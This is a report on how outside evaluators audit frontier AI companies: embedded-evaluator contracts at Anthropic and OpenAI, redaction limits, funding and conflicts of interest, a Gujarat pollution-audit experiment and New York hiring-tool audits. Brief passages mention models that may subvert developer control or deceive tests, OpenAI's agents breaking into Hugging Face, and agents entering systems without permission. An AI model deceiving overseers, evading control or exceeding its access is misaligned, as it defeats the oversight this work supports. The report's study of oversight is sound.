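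Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for confidentiality. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows evaluators this material privately and relies on them to report evidence and conclusions about the risks.

### The contract terms that matter

Eight terms largely decide how much of an evaluator's work reaches the public:

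- **Scope** sets which systems, records and staff the evaluator may examine. A narrow scope can keep an embarrassing subject out of a report without anyone deleting a word.
- **Advance review** lets the company read the report before the public does.
- **Redaction** lets the company remove passages. The permitted grounds are crucial, because "non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees.
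- **Delay** gives the company time to fix a problem before publication. A delay with no time limit can work like a veto.
- **A veto** lets the company stop the report altogether.
- **A right to disclose redactions** lets the evaluator tell readers that something is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.
- **A right to go to a regulator** lets the evaluator report a suspected breach of law despite the duty of confidentiality.
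- **Terms on ending the contract** determine whether the company can cut off access after a bad finding, and how long the evaluator must stay silent afterwards.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day.

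Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started working inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in its offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

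OpenAI followed on 16 November with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a second agreement, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of its terms.

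| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception |
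| What the company may redact | Security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, as Amodei put it in September | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | Yes, in the reports METR published in November | Yes, and explain how they affect the conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

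Under their agreements with Apollo Research, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI may redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This protection is useful, but a company that dislikes a finding can often point to something confidential in the evidence as grounds for redacting it.

Two of OpenAI's restrictions limit what evaluators can publish even before any redaction. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about internal-only models. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

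Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. If someone outside a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That would deter an engineer who wanted to tell evaluators privately that colleagues had skipped a test. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

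METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's control over the timing of publication is harder to judge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for outside assessors already included time to fix problems before findings are published. OpenAI would have less control if it could only request a delay rather than impose one. But Transluce has a reason to agree to such requests, because it hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment whose details the two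 sides have not settled.

Delaying publication makes sense when the findings would help an attacker. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance warning of security vulnerabilities, which criminals could exploit before a fix, and treats flaws in a model's behaviour as a separate category. Many breaches of law are more like behavioural flaws than security vulnerabilities. For example, a report that an agent picks unlicensed photographs would not help an attacker, and the photographers lose out while publication is delayed.

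### The first reports

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. The work began in August, so the October terms may not have governed it, but the reports are the best available example of what the public sees from an evaluation with this much access.

The larger report is about whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included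 other companies' models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't check much of the assessment. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

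Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is plausible, since the evidence was about how to make models improve faster, and Amodei had just called on the industry to slow down. But a company that only wanted to stay ahead of its rivals would give the same reason. Readers can't tell the two motives apart, and nobody outside the company decides whether a particular redaction was necessary.

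The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is closer to a check on developer compliance. It covers another part of Anthropic's August risk report, and METR again read a private version. METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

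Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was not necessarily false, but it left out much of the company's doubt, and an outsider with only the public version would not have known that.

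METR had already published an unfavourable review under earlier terms. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, and published its reviews of both the original and the planned changes so readers could see what had changed.

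These reports show that evaluators can publish unfavorable findings, but not how often they drop or soften one to avoid a dispute. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed another METR review of the August report, so the October promise of no veto is an improvement.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for a more demanding standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and readers could tell careful evaluators from overly friendly ones. She thinks METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, even though METR did not publish its prompts or code. The November assessment of Anthropic falls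 well short of it because of the redactions.

A company can also decide in advance what evaluators may disclose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies received private reports and approved the non-public facts METR could use before METR wrote the public report. This probably causes fewer disputes over the final text, but a fact stays secret unless the company agrees to release it.

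### Five conditions from the evaluators

Before either company announced its terms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on what such arrangements should include. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, sets five conditions. Several signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, so they were partly asking for better terms for their own employers, though all signed in a personal capacity.

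1. **Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control.** METR, Apollo Research and Transluce write their own reports, but Transluce's control stops at the two restrictions OpenAI imposed. Goodfire's role as a helper to OpenAI's researchers fits this condition least well. Whether an evaluator can be independent of a company that supplies free computing is a question about funding as much as contracts.
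2. **Companies should use several evaluators and let them disclose disagreements.** OpenAI has four, but it has given them mostly separate subjects, so they will seldom be in a position to contradict each other. Two teams examining the same evidence would be a stronger check.
3. **Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and speak freely to the company's board.** The letter accepts only time-limited redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information" is much wider, and the ban on publishing results about internal models isn't a redaction process at all. OpenAI does better on access to its board, because the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings and hear its complaints directly.
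4. **Companies should not retaliate.** The letter asks for protection against lawsuits and for funding that survives an unflattering report. Transluce's published terms explain how to escalate a dispute but contain no promise against retaliation. The promise that both companies made under the European Union's code of practice covers only evaluators who get their access under the code.
5. **Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees.** Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest. Transluce states plainly that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and will report which requests for more access OpenAI refused.

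Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need access to people more than documents. But he warned that auditors based in a company's offices will make friends with staff at Friday drinks and find it difficult to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators might help, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

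In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published by the law and policy forum Just Security on 22 October, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The absence of a veto answers only part of that question, because publishing a finding doesn't force a company to act on it. Before Anthropic announced the terms, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for a government agency, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their conclusions.

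Gyges may set too strict a standard, since METR's reports have already revealed things that Anthropic's public documents left out. But the objection is strong when a company has a serious reason to hide something, and having broken the law may well be such a reason.

### If the evaluator finds a breach of law

The companies designed these arrangements to assess safety risks. None of the assessments at OpenAI is meant to check whether the company obtained its training data lawfully, or whether its agents respect copyright or discriminate against job applicants. Evaluators may still find evidence of unlawful conduct, such as a transcript in which an agent enters a computer system without permission. They may also learn whether the company followed its own safety framework, which the law may require it to do.

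Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo Research evaluator that the team released a model without running a test the framework required. The evaluator can't publish the remark without corroboration. They can ask OpenAI to confirm it, or look for proof in the release records if those are within the scope of the assessment. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and the evaluator can't access the records, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limited the conclusions. A regulator reading this would know where to start asking questions, but not what had happened.

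Anthropic's terms create a different problem, because Amodei's grounds for redaction include legally privileged information. In the United States, privilege protects confidential communications in which a company seeks advice from its lawyers. If an engineer had asked the company's lawyers whether skipping the test was lawful, their answer could be the best evidence that the company knew it was breaking the law, and Anthropic could remove it from what the evaluators publish. Companies have a good reason to insist on this, since showing privileged documents to outsiders can destroy the privilege in a later lawsuit. They might also withhold such documents from evaluators entirely.

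It's also unclear whether an evaluator may take the matter to a regulator. Under Transluce's published terms, disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the board committee, with no mention of regulators. Amodei's pledge, as Gyges quotes it, includes a duty to "report incidents" but doesn't name a recipient. The rules are clearer for financial auditors, who have a reporting duty that doesn't come with the role of embedded evaluator. Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act requires the auditor of a public company to tell management and the audit committee about likely illegal acts, and in some serious cases the matter must reach the Securities and Exchange Commission.

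Whistleblower law offers patchy protection. California's SB-53, as passed in 2025, protects employees of a frontier developer whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator employed by METR or Transluce probably doesn't qualify, even if they work beside those employees and do similar work. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act is more useful because it lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of law, without becoming liable under trade secret law. It is less certain whether the Act also defeats a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers contractors and the people who work for them, but it applies to breaches of EU law, and an evaluator in San Francisco may struggle to rely on it.

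An evaluator who suspects a breach would therefore want legal advice early, and the confidentiality rules could also make that advice harder to get. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels and restricts the most sensitive details about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. This reduces the risk of leaks, but those researchers may not include a lawyer. A short clause in each agreement could allow evaluators to consult their own lawyer and report suspected breaches to the relevant authority in confidence, without requiring the company to publish any trade secrets.

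## Who pays the evaluator, and does it matter?

An evaluator with a contractual right to publish a bad finding may still hesitate if the company is paying or if next year's work depends on its goodwill. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a factory no longer chooses and pays the auditor who measures its pollution.

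### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Each plant in the study hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the state regulator. Formal safeguards required auditors to have technical degrees and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed false reports.

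In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the work cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator and divided 473 plants at random into a treatment group of 233 and a control group of 240. The control plants carried on as before. Four things changed for the treatment plants:

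- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

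Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some control plants, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the control auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

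Across all pollutants, 29% of the control auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The treatment cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported higher pollution at the treatment plants, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that the regulator seldom used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, against plants slightly over the limit, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report.

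The experiment does not show that changing who pays is enough, because it tested the four changes together and its sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Paying auditors a flat fee from a pool does little good if the plant can still pick a friendly one, and repeat checks are a weak threat if a reputation for leniency wins business. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

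### What carries over to AI

Much like a control plant, a developer that commissions an evaluation picks the evaluator, pays for the work and can hire someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues point out that banning payment by results doesn't solve this problem, because the auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report.

Bias can be subtler than an invented reading. An evaluator can accept a narrow scope or describe a bad result gently, perhaps without noticing why. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

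The clearest gap in AI auditing is the lack of an agreed measurement. In Gujarat, the limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the second team measured the same chimney with the same technology. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree, and it would be hard to tell which had earned an accuracy bonus.

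Legal compliance is often easier to recheck. A second evaluator can give the same agent the same folder of photographs and count how often it picks a protected one, if the developer still has the version the first evaluator tested. For developer compliance, a second auditor can look up whether the person named in a safety framework approved a release. But when judging whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, a second auditor may only be able to offer another opinion.

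Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Forty-two audit firms were working in the Gujarat study's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields where learning a client's business is expensive.

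### Five ways to pay an evaluator

Organisations that assess AI generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Each source gives a different party a way to influence the result.

| Who pays | How the money reaches the evaluator | Who could lean on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It hires the evaluator directly | The developer, which can hire someone else next time |
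| A pooled levy | Developers pay into a fund, and a separate body hires the evaluator | Whoever runs the fund, which may include the industry |
| Government | A public institute does the work or contracts it out | Politicians who set the budget or want to protect a national company |
| Philanthropy | Donors support a non-profit evaluator | Donors with investments in AI or strong views about it |
| Universities and public grants | Salaries and research grants cover the work | Grant panels, university managers, and companies that supply credits or jobs |

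There is a reasonable case for letting developers pay evaluators. Companies pay for their own financial audits, and donors who fund evaluators can lose interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) advocates fair compensation for evaluators, as part of building an evaluation industry like those in established fields. The risk to an evaluator's independence grows when one client provides much of its income. Other professions commonly question a firm's independence when one client accounts for 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors may struggle to stay below that because there are so few frontier developers.

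A levy most closely resembles the Gujarat reform, provided the developer also stops choosing the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. They also suggest that insurers could pay, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Insurer funding seems better suited to accidents than to legal compliance in general, because an insurer has little reason to look for breaches its policies don't cover. Brundage and colleagues accept that evidence on the alternatives is limited and don't recommend one.

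Governments can fund work on a scale few charities could match. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, though its American counterpart has far less. When the government pays, the developer no longer controls the evaluator's fee, but it still controls the evaluator's access unless the law compels it to cooperate.

METR is probably the best-known evaluator that relies on philanthropy, though it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning that companies let it run their models without charge. Elizabeth Barnes of METR explains that it competes with AI companies for staff. Refusing the companies' money therefore makes METR more dependent on donors who can help it pay competitive salaries.

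Many academics with secure university posts depend on AI companies for computing credits, grants or their next job, even though they look like the most independent evaluators. A researcher who loses free credits may have to run smaller tests, which might detect only a large gap in how a hiring system treats men and women. A doctoral student who hopes to work at a frontier company also has a reason not to embarrass it. These pressures are plausible, though it's unclear how often they change what academics publish. Public grants that covered computing costs would remove the pressure to keep free credits.

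Brundage and colleagues want to train graduate students and other academics to take part in audits, partly because the work would give them extra income. Training them would help with the shortage of auditors, but if developers paid the fees, academics would have the same conflict of interest as other auditors.

Money is only one way to lose independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three questions and take the lowest grade as the overall result:

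- Who controls and pays the auditor? A separate organisation that the audited company pays, which they describe as the usual arrangement today, falls short of the top grade.
- Does any AI system that the auditor uses share components, such as the underlying model, with the system under audit? If so, both may miss the same faults.
- Could the company have altered the evidence without anyone noticing?

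An evaluator with government funding and a legal right of access could get a 3 on the first question but only a 1 overall, because the evidence came from logs that the developer controlled. The scale is a proposal supported by a mathematical argument, and it has no track record of predicting which audits turn out to be wrong. But it is a useful reminder that a levy would not make a developer's records more reliable.

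### Who counts as independent?

Who pays the evaluator became a public dispute in September 2026, as AI companies and the White House looked for outsiders to check the most advanced models. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics had singled out people at METR, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for their links to the companies and to effective altruism. This philanthropic movement tries to do the most good with the money available and has spent heavily on AI safety.

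One of the investigation's leaders is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials defended such moves by saying that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well placed to evaluate their models.

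The two complaints concern opposite biases. Friends and former colleagues at a company might make an evaluator too lenient, while a donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might favour evaluators who find danger. Neither tie proves that a particular finding is wrong, but a reader would want to know about both. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and argues that an accountant with ties this close to a client would probably have to withdraw.

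In November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extended the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of evaluators behind that autumn's open letter on embedded access. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. The post compares this to oil companies' investors paying for environmental inspectors through a foundation. It cites no case of a donor changing a finding, and it focuses more on structure and public trust than on any individual's conduct.

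A follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), makes more specific criticisms of AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they did so recently or hope to do so soon. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

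One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the correct answer to the checklist's question was "No". Bak-Coleman's source for the job discussions is the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. Another example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI's models and received an investment from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the assessment for that reason alone.

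These gaps would be fairly easy to close. A longer look-back period and a question about job offers would each add only a line. Excluding everyone with a conflict would be harder, because too few evaluators might remain. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting people who recently left a frontier company do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

### Accreditation, disclosure, liability and re-inspection

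Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) criticises the White House accord of 29 September, in which large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain customers if these became requirements. But the accord does leave a gap, because two companies could both keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

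Accreditation means that a recognised body has checked an auditor's competence and can withdraw its approval. It helps buyers who can't judge technical skill, and a public register, an idea California has taken up, lets them easily check whether an auditor is accredited. But Gujarat's auditors already had certificates, and some of the same firms reported more honestly once the researchers changed how they were chosen, paid and checked, so lack of skill was not the main problem. Accreditation does little about a bad incentive unless the accrediting body withdraws it from auditors who give in to that incentive.

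Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers decide how much to trust a report, but the conflict remains. Disclosure works best when readers can consult another evaluator's report. If only one evaluator has seen a developer's internal records, a reader who distrusts that evaluator has no other assessment of them to consult.

Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful and lets people who relied on a false assurance sue. But a small non-profit could never pay for the harm that a widely used model might do. A developer might also sue an auditor over an honest report that damaged the developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues worry that liability would lead auditors to refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, drafted so that at least one of the developer and the auditor is always responsible.

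Re-inspection is the most direct way to catch a false report. It works only if the second inspector is independent of the first and the evidence still exists.

American financial auditing combines several of these remedies. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts and also sold Enron consulting services. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limited the consulting that auditors can sell to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, inspects their audits and can fine them. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress didn't require it, and American companies still choose and pay their auditors.

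Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Governments would approve its standards, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They suggest, among other methods, having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. The second auditor would need all the original records, including any the first auditor decided not to mention.

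## Have legally required audits worked?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly independent audit of certain automated hiring tools. The European Union began requiring yearly audits of the largest online platforms in August 2023. New York's law has largely failed so far. Few employers have published an audit, and those audits often can't show whether a tool treats applicants equally. The European law gives auditors more access and carries much larger fines, but many of its duties are so broad that auditors have to decide what they mean.

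### What New York requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to replace or substantially assist human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit and candidates receive notice. The duty therefore falls on the deployer, although the audit measures how the tool behaves.

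The employer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result, repeat the audit every year and post a summary on its website. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

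If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70. If a tool only scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

American regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer whose tool has a ratio of even 0.20 satisfies the law's audit requirement by publishing the figure, and may keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, so the published figure could be used as evidence against the employer.

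### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were complying. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a diligent job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed something.

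The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers in general. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. But employers have to post the audits on their websites, and even trained students had trouble finding them among privacy policies, diversity statements and other legal notices.

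Wright and colleagues explain that an outsider can't tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law, a situation they call "null compliance". Such an employer may not use a hiring tool at all, or may use one that it believes the law doesn't cover. It may also have an audit that it has decided not to post, which would be a breach.

The definition of a covered tool causes much of the trouble. A tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy the same software to rank applicants. If one gives the ranking 60% of the weight and the other gives it 40% and an interview 60%, only the first needs an audit, even though an applicant would see no difference.

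Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and the law offers no formal way to challenge their decision. Of the 26 companies that replied to the researchers, 23 said it did not apply to them. One company used tools of the kind the law covers elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which is a legitimate way to comply. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

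Groves (2024) reports in *Code & conduct* that the city changed the law's scope considerably while drafting the rules. The original proposal placed the audit duty on the companies that develop and sell the tools, but the final version placed it on employers. One interviewee, whose company helps clients prepare for audits, blamed heavy lobbying by large employment companies for the narrower scope.

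Employers also have reasons not to publish a bad result. A penalty of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues describe one employer that removed its report from the web before their study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

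In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and concluded that the law "has not effectively established an auditing regime". The auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed. This is partly because the law regulates employers, most of whom lease their hiring tools from vendors that control the software and its training data.

### What the published audits contain

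For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditing firms. The search took hundreds of hours because the city doesn't keep a public register, and some employers had overwritten the previous year's audit at the same web address. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team has published its data and code.

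In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386. The two findings are compatible because their reports contained about 30 ratios each, so low ratios can be rare overall and still appear in many audits. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, particularly in small groups, so a single one is weak evidence that a tool discriminates.

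A high ratio can be just as misleading, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed. The auditor leaves these applicants out of the calculation. If x applicants are missing, the true selection rate for a group lies somewhere in this range:

selected / (known applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (known applicants + x)

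The extremes assume that all the missing applicants belong to that group and that the tool rejected or selected all of them. For example, a tool might advance 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, giving a reassuring ratio of 0.90. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex, the selection rate for women could be as low as 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. The rate could also be as high as 65/120, or 54.2%, and the ratio would rise to 1.08.

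Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. That still leaves considerable doubt about results that many readers would take to show no problem.

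Some audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit could in theory include none of the employer's own applicants. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to share some results. An airline and a drug company presumably attract different applicants and may set different cut-off scores, so a shared result may not describe either well.

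Auditors may also use "test data" if there are too few real applicants, and about 16% of the reports did so. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which can't show how the tool treats people. Another used test data that produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Even a competent audit of real applicants can miss harm caused by a scoring tool. The rules have auditors compare groups at the median score, but an employer with thousands of applicants might interview only the top tenth. Two groups can do equally well at the median even though one is much less likely to reach the top tenth.

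Some companies still made large claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not appear to report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor gave "pass" marks, including to tools that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

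### One problem or seventeen?

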